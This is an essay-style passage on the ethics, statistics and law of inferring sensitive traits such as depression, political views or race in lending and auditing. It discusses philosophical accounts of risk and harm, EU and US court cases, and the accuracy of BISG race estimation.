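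Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours, which includes both their equality with others and their autonomy. But for Eidelson, discrimination is first of all a form of differential treatment, with a special connection to ascribing some property to one person and not another. The lender ascribes depression to 150 applicants and then treats them exactly like the other 850. On this view, that isn't discrimination unless attaching a flag to someone's record already counts as treating her differently.

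Eidelson's objection applies more clearly to the loan officer who holds the flag against an applicant, if he thinks less of her as a person because of her supposed illness. It is debatable, though, whether he has disfavoured her when she got the loan. Someone could also argue that the lender showed disrespect by prying into its applicants' health at all. That may be right, but the complaint is then about prying, and it would apply equally if the lender had pried into everyone's health and found nobody ill.

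### Independence as a barrier to inference

Although fairness measures don't respond to an unused inference, one of them is mathematically the same as a guarantee that nobody can draw a certain inference. Suppose the lender's model turns each applicant's records into a list of numbers, W, before it estimates anything. Computer scientists call such a list a representation. W is statistically independent of depression if every value of W is as common among applicants with depression as among the rest:

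P(W = w | A = 1) = P(W = w | A = 0), for every w

Both sides must then equal P(W = w), the share of all applicants with that value. By Bayes' rule,

P(A = 1 | W = w) = P(W = w | A = 1) × P(A = 1) / P(W = w) = P(A = 1)

Someone who sees an applicant's W should therefore still think she has a 10% chance of having depression. The best guess is that she doesn't have it, which is right for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, but anyone who knew the base rate could have made that guess without seeing W.

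Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. If a lender approves 70% of applicants with depression and 70% of those without it, an outsider who learns only that a woman got a loan learns nothing about whether she has depression. Dwork and colleagues make the same observation about statistical parity, their version of demographic parity.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, work out what an outsider can learn when parity fails. They use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of guesses that are right in each group, so that calling everyone healthy scores only 0.5. The best balanced accuracy that anyone can achieve from a yes-or-no decision is

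½ × (1 + gap)

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. If the lender rejects everyone with a flag, the gap is 0.35 and the best score is 0.675. To get it, an outsider guesses that rejected applicants have depression and approved applicants don't, which is right for 72 of the 100 and 567 of the 900.

The software flags 60% of applicants with depression and 10% of the others, so by the same formula, someone who can read the flags can score 0.75. That score stays the same however fair the lender's decisions are. Parity in decisions protects applicants from people who see only the decisions, but it doesn't change what the lender itself has inferred. To rule out the flag, the lender would have to make everything it keeps about applicants, including the spending records, independent of depression.

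Aalmoes and colleagues also tested the connection on real data. They trained models to predict outcomes such as income, then tried to infer people's sex or race from the predictions. They inferred sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on US census data, and reached 0.79 with a model that predicted age from photographs. They then retrained the models with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the trait from the first network's output, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The inferences became little better than chance, but the models' own predictions also became less accurate. Another method, which enforces demographic parity directly, reduced accuracy by 15% on the census data and by 5% on medical data.

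Equalised odds does not prevent decisions from revealing a sensitive attribute. If people with depression repaid less often, a lender could satisfy equalised odds and still approve them less often than other applicants, so its decisions would reveal something about who was depressed.

Even full independence protects only the trait it covers. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that wants to reach people with HIV. If the system shows the advertisement to the same share of people with and without HIV, the advertiser can't single out those with HIV. But it could still target people who have developed AIDS by arranging for them to be most of the people with HIV who see the advertisement. Independence can also fail to protect a trait when someone combines W with another fact. If a high W went with depression in men and with good health in women, W might be independent of depression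 overall and still reveal a great deal about it to anyone who knew the applicant's sex.

The barrier also works only against people who don't have the original data. Dwork and colleagues were considering online advertising, where a tracking network collected people's browsing and shopping histories and used them to sort people into 66 groups. The bank Capital One then used a visitor's group to decide which credit card to show. The network could in principle choose groups that revealed nothing about a protected trait, but to check this, it would need to know or infer who had the trait.

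## Whether an unused inference leaves anyone worse off

If a lender stores an inferred sensitive attribute but never uses it, the inference doesn't affect fairness measures because it changes nobody's loan. The applicant could still be worse off. The information might leak, and until then the lender has something it could use against her. She may also be upset if she finds out.

### The expected cost of a stored flag

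Someone who steals the lender's database could publish the flags or sell them to an insurer. The lender could also sell its records, or a new manager could add the flag to the approval rule.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the flags leak, and that a leak would cost each flagged applicant €2,000 on average, mostly through dearer insurance. The expected harm is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size:

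0.01 × €2,000 = €20 per applicant per year

The expected loss for all 150 flagged applicants together is €3,000 a year. If the lender keeps the flags for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Counting only the first leak, each applicant's expected loss over those ten years is about €191.

The flag accounts for only part of this loss. A thief who gets the flags will probably get the spending records too, and could run similar software on them. If one thief in five would do so, each applicant would face an expected loss of €4 a year even if the lender had never inferred anything, so the flag adds only €16. As such software becomes cheaper and more thieves use it, the flag will add less.

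These figures are useful for deciding what the lender should do. Deleting the flags would save the applicants an expected €2,400 a year between them, and the lender would lose nothing, since it doesn't use them. But in most years nobody loses anything, and in a year with a leak 150 people lose an average of €2,000 each, so no applicant ever loses €20. In a year without a leak, the flag harms an applicant only if bearing the risk is itself a harm.

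### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Philosophers test this idea on pure risks, which never lead to the harm they threaten and are never known to the person at risk. A flag that never leaks creates a pure risk for an applicant who never hears of it. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks a pure risk can be a harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that it can't. Both accept Feinberg's account, on which a harm is a setback to someone's interests.

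Oberdiek starts from the view that an autonomous person needs enough acceptable options to choose from. If Beth lays a trap on a path Adam could have taken, he has one fewer safe option. Oberdiek thinks this sets back Adam's interests even if Adam stays at home and never learns of the trap.

Rowe replies that a trap actually makes the path unsafe, whereas Oberdiek mostly defines a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. In Rowe's example, Beth points a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of being shot, yet he is never in danger. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that a degree of belief can't set back anyone's interests.

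The flag isn't much like a trap anyway. Adam can avoid the trap by taking another path, but whether the flag leaks depends on thieves and the lender's security staff, so the flag doesn't close off anything the applicant might do next. Oberdiek could say that the flag makes an option she has already taken, keeping quiet about her illness, less safe.

Claire Finkelstein avoids the problem of the blank by treating risks as objective facts, such as how often something happens in similar cases. She argues that people prefer not to face a chance of harm, so imposing one on them thwarts a preference and leaves them worse off. Rowe answers by imagining a machine that tumbles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. Suppose someone who knows every cause can predict perfectly that number 13 won't come out. Rowe says a guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction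 would pay nothing to remove the risk, whereas removing it would be worth paying something for if the risk were itself a harm.

Stefánsson defends a version of Finkelstein's conclusion in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. On his account, the objective probability of an event is how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it, given all the relevant facts that can be known. He compares such a risk to the temperature. Facts about the world determine both, and either can make it unsafe for a woman with a weak heart to go for a run, whether or not she knows about it. If someone could predict that number 13 won't come out, the objective probability is zero and Adam faces no risk, so Rowe's example doesn't show that risks are harmless.

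This answers Rowe, but it makes the claim much harder to apply. If anyone could in principle have known that the lender's database would never leak, the flag never put the applicants at risk. So an applicant couldn't use the fact that 1% of similar databases leak each year to show that the flag harmed her.

Most philosophers seem to agree with Rowe. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that exposure to unwanted risks can itself harm people, but describes the opposite view as dominant. Bowen, in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most. Since risk matters morally in many other cases too, Bowen concludes that harm can't explain why it matters.

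Someone who objects to the lender's flag can therefore drop the claim of harm and say that the lender wronged its applicants by putting them at risk for no reason. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong, as when Beth wrongs Adam by pulling the trigger even though the gun held only a blank. Oberdiek also defends this narrower claim, and Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013) notes that he does so without relying on any distress the risk causes. In law, Adar and Perry's *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) proposes letting people sue over unreasonable risks even if no injury follows.

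This objection applies readily to the lender, which gains nothing from the flag that could justify even a small risk. But the objection is to storing dangerous and useless information. It would hardly apply if the software deleted each flag a second after producing it, even though the lender would have inferred just as much.

### Power that nobody uses

Some political philosophers think a person is worse off as soon as someone else could interfere with her at will. On the republican account of freedom, which Philip Pettit did most to revive, people are unfree if they are subject to another person's unchecked power, which republicans call domination. The standard example is a slave whose master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with him, but that depends on his master's kindness, so he has good reason to keep his master happy.

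The flag seems to give the lender power of this kind. The lender could start charging flagged applicants more, or offer them expensive credit when they seem least able to think it through. Unlike the argument from risk, this argument doesn't depend on how likely the lender is to do so, since a master has this power even if he will almost certainly never use it cruelly. The argument also applies to the 90 applicants with false flags, because the lender could refuse them loans as easily as it could refuse the 60 who are ill.

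However, knowing something about a person gives you power over her only if you can also affect her life. A stranger on another continent who read the flag could do very little with it. The lender has power over its applicants mainly because they need loans, and the flag gives it one more way to use that power. Even so, the flag adds little, because a lender with the records and the software could produce the flags again in an afternoon. The republican argument therefore supports regulating predictive models before anyone uses them, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose, more than it supports an objection to drawing an inference.

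Critics can also object that, by this argument, almost all knowledge about other people is objectionable. A friend who knows about your affair could end your marriage tomorrow, and your doctor or an observant neighbour might be able to do as much damage. If all these people dominate you, you can be free only if nobody knows you.

Republicans can answer that power dominates only if nothing holds it in check. A doctor who gossips about patients may lose her licence, so she can't reveal your secrets at will. This answer is less convincing for the friend, who may have nothing to fear except your anger. Whether the lender dominates applicants depends on the law. Article 9 of the GDPR limits what a European lender may do with the flag, but applicants who don't know about the flag can't complain about it, so the limit may be a weak check in practice.

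Republicans should therefore want the lender to tell applicants about the flag so they can challenge it, even if the news makes them feel watched.

### How people react to inferences about them

People rarely see what companies infer about them, so researchers studying their reactions have to show them some inferences first. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, did this with 18 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model. The researchers built a tool that extracted facts from each participant's past conversations and inferred things the participant had never stated. Each participant chose six inferences about themselves to rate, and the tool added six that it had judged especially sensitive. One participant rated only eleven, so there were 215 ratings.

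Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, rating their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and they reported more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort at 2 or lower for at least one inference. They were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. Those 23 inferences averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated.

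Inaccurate inferences bothered people much more often than accurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate (9%) and 22 of the about 34 they considered inaccurate (roughly 65%). If the lender's applicants reacted the same way, the 90 flagged wrongly would be more likely to mind than the 60 who have depression. Still, the accurate inferences that made people uncomfortable tended to be about things like gender identity and emotional struggles, which are closer to depression than most of what the tool inferred.

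Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot's provider used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. However, some complaints didn't depend on any later use. One participant agreed with an inference about how she planned things but couldn't see why the system would want to know. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences low for usefulness.

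In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group, 240 American adults. Each participant read four short texts from a synthetic dataset, supposedly written by other people, and guessed what a language model could infer about the writer, such as age, income or occupation. The researchers revealed the answer and asked how concerned the participant would be about including that text in a chatbot conversation. About 28% were not at all concerned about any of their four texts, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Concern varied little with the kind of trait.

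Neither study shows how most people would react to a lender that had looked for signs of depression. Monteiro and colleagues studied a small group of people who knew a lot about AI and were willing to run their own chat histories through the tool. Wang and colleagues' participants read about invented people, and none of the eight traits was an illness.

A more basic limit is that the researchers revealed every inference they asked about, so the studies can't measure what an inference does to someone who never learns of it. This limit doesn't matter if Calo is right that an unused inference can do harm only once its subject learns of it.

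Thomas Nagel's argument about betrayal offers a reply. Finding out that a friend has betrayed us makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, so betrayal can't be bad only because finding out makes us unhappy. Similarly, an applicant who is angry about the flag is angry that the lender looked into her health, not that she was told. If that is right, people's reactions to finding out are evidence of what they had a stake in even before they knew. But the mild reactions then count as evidence too, and together the reactions suggest that people have little stake in most of the inferences a chatbot could draw about them and a strong stake in a few.

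### Self-censorship

People who expect others to draw conclusions about them may avoid things they have a right to do. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Someone who believes that lenders look for signs of depression might put off seeing a therapist, or pay in cash. She would be worse off even if the inference never affected a lender's decision.

Some of the best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics. He found that traffic dropped immediately after June 2013, when newspapers began to report Edward Snowden's revelations about the US National Security Agency, and that the longer-term trend also changed. People may fear a government that can arrest them more than a lender that can guess at their health, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of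 how people respond to lenders.

The timing is more informative. The agency had been collecting data for years before June 2013, but readers could react to the programme only once they had heard of it. Some of those who then stayed away may have been people whose reading the agency had never looked at. The same would be true of our lender's applicants:

| | She believes the lender looks for depression | She has no idea |
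|---|---|---|
| The lender looks for it | Possible distress and self-censorship; the flag could leak or be put to use | The flag could leak or be put to use |
| The lender doesn't | Possible distress and self-censorship | No effect |

Distress and self-censorship depend on what an applicant believes, whether or not the belief is true, so a single secret inference causes neither. A widespread practice of inferring illnesses might cause them, because people would eventually hear about it. Even customers of lenders that infer nothing might then become more careful.

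Being more careful may not help much. Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rewrite each text so that a language model could no longer infer the trait. Although the participants knew which trait to hide, only 28% of their rewrites worked. In one text, the writer mentions that "folks respected me driving them around more", and the model inferred that he was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to say that people took him more seriously when he "gave them rides", but the model still inferred his occupation. ChatGPT's rewrites worked half the time. People who censor themselves to avoid an inference may therefore give up something they wanted to say and still not prevent the inference.

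### Austrian Post

A court has considered an unused inference much like the lender's. From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. It meant to sell the results to parties for election campaigns. One man found out that the company had rated him as having a high affinity with the FPÖ, a far-right party. According to the Austrian consumer association VKI (2023), the company hadn't passed this on because he had put himself on a register of people who don't want advertising.

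He was insulted and angry. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), he claimed to have suffered great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked the Austrian courts for €1,000 and, according to RDIPP's *The CJEU on compensation of non-material damages arising from violation of GDPR* (2023), for an order to stop the company processing his data.

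He won the order, and the Austrian Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal against it. The court held in 2021 that the estimate was special category data because it attributed a political opinion to him, and that the company had acted unlawfully by calculating it without his explicit consent, as CMS's *Landmark ruling of the European Court of Justice on compensation* (2023) reports. He didn't have to prove that anyone else had seen the estimate or that it had done him any damage.

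Whether he should receive compensation was harder to decide. The lower courts had refused it because they didn't consider his complaint serious enough. They found no damage beyond a temporary emotional upset, according to the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2023). The Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a breach of the GDPR was enough for compensation, and whether the consequences had to be worse than annoyance.

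In May 2023, the Court of Justice held that a person can get compensation only if someone broke the GDPR, the person suffered damage and the breach caused the damage. The damage doesn't have to reach any particular level of seriousness. The man therefore couldn't get €1,000 merely because the company had guessed at his politics, but nor could the Austrian courts reject his claim merely because his upset was minor. The Court left them to apply these rules to his claim.

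The judgment didn't settle what counts as damage if it isn't financial or physical. As Inforrm (2023) points out, the Court didn't directly address whether losing control over one's data is enough. In a parallel case, *6Ob120/21x* (2021), the Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) had paused a woman's claim for €2,500 until the Court of Justice ruled. She said she had lost control over her data and felt uneasy that a company had information about her she would never have disclosed voluntarily. Her complaint is close to the one our applicants would have, because she objected to the company having the information at all.

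The Court of Justice has since interpreted "damage" fairly broadly, but it still requires proof that the person suffered some. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which arose from a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that fear of misuse can itself be damage. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), it accepted that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can be enough, if the person shows that she suffered damage from it. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), it confirmed that feelings such as fear or annoyance can qualify.

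In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within about half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse doesn't justify compensation if no outsider has learned the contents of the data.

A European applicant who learned of the lender's flag and was upset by it would therefore have a reasonable claim. An applicant who never learned of it would have no fear or annoyance to prove. She might argue that she had lost control of her health information, but the Court accepted that argument in a case about data published online, whereas the flag never left the lender.

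### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In an American case, the inferences were cruder and mostly unused. The credit agency TransUnion sold businesses an alert for customers whose names matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after a credit check produced one of these alerts.

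Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. A jury awarded each of them over $7,000, about $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court because they had suffered no concrete harm.

Of the 8,185 people, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 to other businesses, and the Court found that this harmed them much as defamation would. The other 6,332 had alerts in TransUnion's internal files, but both sides agreed that the company hadn't sent these to any potential creditor between January and July 2011. The Court compared the files to an insulting letter that harms nobody because its writer leaves it in a desk drawer.

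TransUnion may still have sent out some of those 6,332 alerts. The claim covered 46 months, and the agreement covered only seven of them. Ramirez's lawyers argued that many of the alerts had probably gone out in the other months. The Court called this a serious argument but held that they should have proved it.

They also argued that the 6,332 had been at risk. The Court replied that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent harm, but that risk alone doesn't justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and so has no grounds to sue. Rowe would presumably agree that the risk didn't harm her, since he takes the same view of a pedestrian whom a drunk driver narrowly misses.

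The Court also said that the risk was too speculative, which is less convincing. TransUnion had sent out reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people, or 23%, in only seven months. Everyone in the lawsuit had asked for a copy of their credit report, and the Court noted that people usually do this when they are planning something that will lead to a credit check. A lender's applicants with a 23% chance of exposure in seven months would have good reason to worry, but they would have to know about the risk. The Court pointed out that many of the other 6,332 people would have learned of their supposed injury only when a cheque for it arrived.

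Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenting justices, objected that Congress had decided such conduct deserved redress and that the Constitution didn't stop people from seeking it. He thought the question was whether people were asserting their own rights. The disagreement closely matches the distinction between harms and wrongs. The majority let people sue only if they had been harmed, while the dissenters would have let them sue because TransUnion had breached a duty it owed to each of them.

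The judgment is also a poor guide to accurate inferences because it relies on a comparison with defamation. Defamation requires that someone else receive the false statement, so a claim based on an alert in a closed file was bound to fail. An applicant whose flag was correct would more naturally compare the lender's conduct to intrusion upon seclusion, the American tort of prying into someone's private affairs. The Court listed that tort among the traditional harms that can support a lawsuit, and it doesn't require that anyone pass the information on. The comparison depends on whether inferring an illness is enough like looking through someone's papers, and Munch thinks it can be.

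### What each court required

| | Austrian Post | TransUnion (the 6,332) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company break the law? | Yes | The Court assumed so |
| Is that enough for compensation? | No | No |
| Can distress justify compensation? | Yes, even if minor, with proof | The Court left this open |
| What does an order to stop require? | Unlawful processing | A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm |

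Both courts refused to treat an unlawful inference as damage in itself. They differ most over what a person can do before any damage occurs. The Austrian was able to stop the company from processing his data simply because it had no right to, while an American in his position would first have to persuade a federal court that harm was imminent.

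## Inferring traits in order to detect discrimination

Some organisations guess people's race or sex to check whether they treat groups differently. A lender can't compare its approval rates for Black and white applicants without knowing or estimating each applicant's race. For loans other than mortgages, American lenders generally don't have this information, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations mostly forbid them to ask. The ban is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes it harder to tell when lenders are discriminating.

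Like the lender's unread flag, an inference made only for an audit changes no decision about the person, but it has a purpose that the flag lacks.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from health research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, describes its version in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014):

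1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. For example, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white.
2. Find the applicant's address on a census map, ideally down to the block group, a small neighbourhood area.
3. Work out what share of the country's adults in each racial group live in that area.
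4. Combine the two sets of figures with Bayes' rule.

The formula for the last step is

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Take an applicant named Smith and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that every Smith is either white (73%) or Black (27%). Her block group has 300 white and 600 Black adults, and the country has 150 million white and 30 million Black adults. So 2 in every million white adults live in her block group, and 20 in every million Black adults:

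P(Black | Smith, place) = (0.27 × 20) / (0.27 × 20 + 0.73 × 2) = 5.4 / 6.86 ≈ 0.79

Her surname alone suggests that she is white, but adding her address raises the estimated chance that she is Black to 79%. If she moved to a block group with 600 white and 60 Black adults, the estimate would drop to about 16%.

The formula assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can fail because the racial groups are so broad. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The surname list also leaves out about 10% of the population, whom the CFPB drops from its analysis. These people are not a random sample, because the list omits many minority surnames that are rare (*Observing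 Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024).

Few countries have the data that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that uses lists of names typical of each group instead of a full table of surnames by race.

### How good estimates can give the wrong gap

McCartan and colleagues find that BISG's probabilities are generally well calibrated, so about 79% of people given a 0.79 probability of being Black are Black. But an auditor using these probabilities can still get the disparity badly wrong.

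Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, all Black or white. Half live in a mostly Black area, where each has an 80% chance of being Black. The other half live in a mostly white area, where each has a 20% chance of being Black. The lender approves 640 of the first 1,000 and 760 of the second 1,000.

The auditor could weight each applicant by the probabilities, so that someone with a score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The estimated approval rate for Black applicants is then (0.8 × 640 + 0.2 × 760) / 1,000 = 66.4%. The rate for white applicants is 73.6%, so the gap is 7.2 points. Or the auditor could use a threshold, treating everyone with a score above 0.5 as Black and everyone else as white. The gap is then 76% − 64% = 12 points.

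Two different lenders could have produced these figures. One approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants wherever they live. The other ignores race but approves fewer people in the mostly Black area.

| | True gap | Weighted estimate | Threshold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that treats races differently | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Lender that treats areas differently | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |

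The auditor can't tell these lenders apart. Weighting gives the right answer only if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. McCartan and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the size of the error. If Y is 1 for an approved applicant and R is 1 for a Black applicant, the estimated approval rate for Black applicants is wrong by

−E[Cov(Y, R | surname, place)] / P(R = 1)

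For the first lender, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032 in each area, and half the applicants are Black. The estimate is therefore too high by 0.032 / 0.5 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, so the auditor gets 66.4% instead of 60%. Weighting works worst for a lender that discriminates by race itself, the kind of discrimination the auditor most wants to find.

McCartan and colleagues tested this on North Carolina's voter file, in which voters state their own race. The share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but weighting estimated the gap at only 24.1 points. Their method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.5 points from the same probabilities. BIRDiE assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. This assumption is often reasonable, but not if the decision-maker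 discriminates by name.

Married women can also break the assumptions behind these methods. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), BISG gives a person named Diaz in one Californian postcode an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. A white woman there who took the name from her husband would get the same figures. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) derives the resulting error in the estimate for women of a given race:

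bias = m(1 − m)(a_o − a_m)δ / (m·a_m + (1 − m)·a_o)

Here m is the share of these women whose married surname comes from another race. The method assigns those women to their own race with probability a_m and the rest with probability a_o, and δ is the difference in outcomes between the two groups. If m is 0.2, a_m is 0.3, a_o is 0.8 and δ is 10 points, the estimate is off by about 1.1 points. That error would hardly matter if the gap being measured were 20 points, but it would matter if the gap were 2.

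Researchers don't always report this uncertainty. Many studies treat the estimated probabilities as if they were known exactly, according to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024).

### American lending enforcement

The CFPB estimated borrowers' race after lenders had made the loans, so its estimates couldn't affect who got a loan. In its best-known case, it studied about 800,000 car loans that the finance company Ally made in one year, as described in Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016). Ally agreed to pay $98 million to settle the charges.

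The car-loan industry commissioned a study that tested the method on mortgage borrowers whose race was on record. At a cut-off of 80%, the method correctly identified Black borrowers less than 25% of the time and inflated the disparity in the interest they paid by 87%, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The industry had an obvious interest in this result, but CFPB officials had also acknowledged internally that their method might overestimate disparities, according to the magazine's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology* (2015). McCartan and colleagues mostly warn of underestimates. The two lenders in the table show that both errors can happen.

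The CFPB could estimate the gap from probabilities alone, but to pay compensation under the settlement, someone had to decide which borrowers qualified. Edgeworth Economics points out that BISG can't do this by itself, because it doesn't establish any individual borrower's race.

This kind of enforcement has largely ended at the federal level. In spring 2026, the CFPB told Congress that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so a gap that the lender didn't intend no longer breaches it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued on 29 October to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over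 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026), the second such lawsuit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Audits may still matter under state law, because the attorneys general of 14 states say in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their states' bans on unjustified disparate impact remain in force.

### Meta's housing adverts

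In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of showing housing adverts to some groups more than others. Under a settlement, Meta built a Variance Reduction System, which compares the audience eligible to see an advert under the advertiser's choices with the audience that actually sees it. If 30% of the eligible audience but only 15% of the actual audience were Black, for example, the system would try to narrow the gap. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system relies on estimates of it (IoT World Today, *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*).

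An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, issued five reports verifying Meta's compliance figures between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The settlement guaranteed court oversight only until 27 June 2026.

Meta's system goes further than an audit because its estimates affect who sees an advert. Comparing the two audiences requires only group totals, but correcting a gap means changing what some people see. Someone who objects only to unused inferences has no reason to object to this system, and someone who cares only about outcomes should judge it by whether the gaps shrink.

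### Airbnb's study of perceived race

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts turned guests down because of race. Hosts react to the race a guest appears to be, so Airbnb measured perceived race. This removes part of the misclassification problem. If a host mistakes a white guest for a Black guest and refuses him for that reason, a record of his actual race would hide the discrimination.

Airbnb's engineers describe the design of the study, Project Lighthouse, in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022). Airbnb first alters guests' records so that each one looks the same as several others. If only one guest had 11 acceptances and one rejection, for example, Airbnb would make those numbers less precise or remove them. It then sends profile photos and first names to an outside partner, which judges each guest's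 perceived race. Encryption stops Airbnb from retrieving what it sent and linking it back to the altered records.

Pooling alone isn't enough, because if every guest with two acceptances and one rejection was perceived as Black, anyone who knew that a guest had this history could work out how the partner had classified her. Airbnb therefore alters some of the data so that each pool contains more than one perceived race. Someone with access to the data then can't be certain how a guest was classified, but could still guess better than they could without it.

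The engineers estimate that anonymising the data increases the smallest effect they can detect by up to 20%. A study that could have detected a change of 1 point might detect only changes of 1.2 points or more. Since the smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, Airbnb would need up to 1.44 times as many bookings to detect a 1-point change.

In 2021, guests perceived to be Black succeeded in booking on Airbnb 91.4% of the time, and guests perceived to be white 94.1%. These figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests (Fortune, 2022). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that by 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.4. Airbnb had made it easier to book without a host's approval and to collect reviews, which guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely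 to have. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much these changes contributed, but Airbnb could not have measured the gap without inferring guests' perceived race. In September 2026 its website still described the project as active, though the latest report dates from December 2024.

### Traits that people hide

These programmes are easier to defend because many people make no secret of their race. An audit for sexual orientation would have to infer something that some people hide from their families. Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 users are gay, and its software correctly classifies 90% of gay users and 90% of everyone else. It flags 450 gay users and 950 others, so only 32% of those flagged are gay. If the platform's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for gay users, the gap between flagged and unflagged users is only about 6 points. The platform would have labelled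 1,400 people as gay, most of them wrongly, and greatly underestimated the disparity.

Gender identity is even harder to infer, because the only good evidence is usually what the person says. Software that classifies a trans woman from her photograph can at best estimate how strangers see her. That estimate could help in a study of how hosts treat guests, but it would be a poor way to find out how a platform treats trans people who keep their identity private.

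Another risk is that someone will reuse the inferences. A list that shows which guests appear to be Black would help anyone who wanted to turn them away. Airbnb's engineers worried about misuse inside and outside the company, whether the labels were right or wrong.

### Asking, outsourcing and encrypting

The simplest alternative to inferring a trait is to ask people and let them refuse, but those who answer may not be representative. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, then sends everyone a survey asking their race. If 40% of approved applicants answer but only 20% of rejected ones do, the approval rates among those who answer are 75% and 89%. The measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. Asking before the decision would help, but applicants might reasonably fear that the lender will use the answer.

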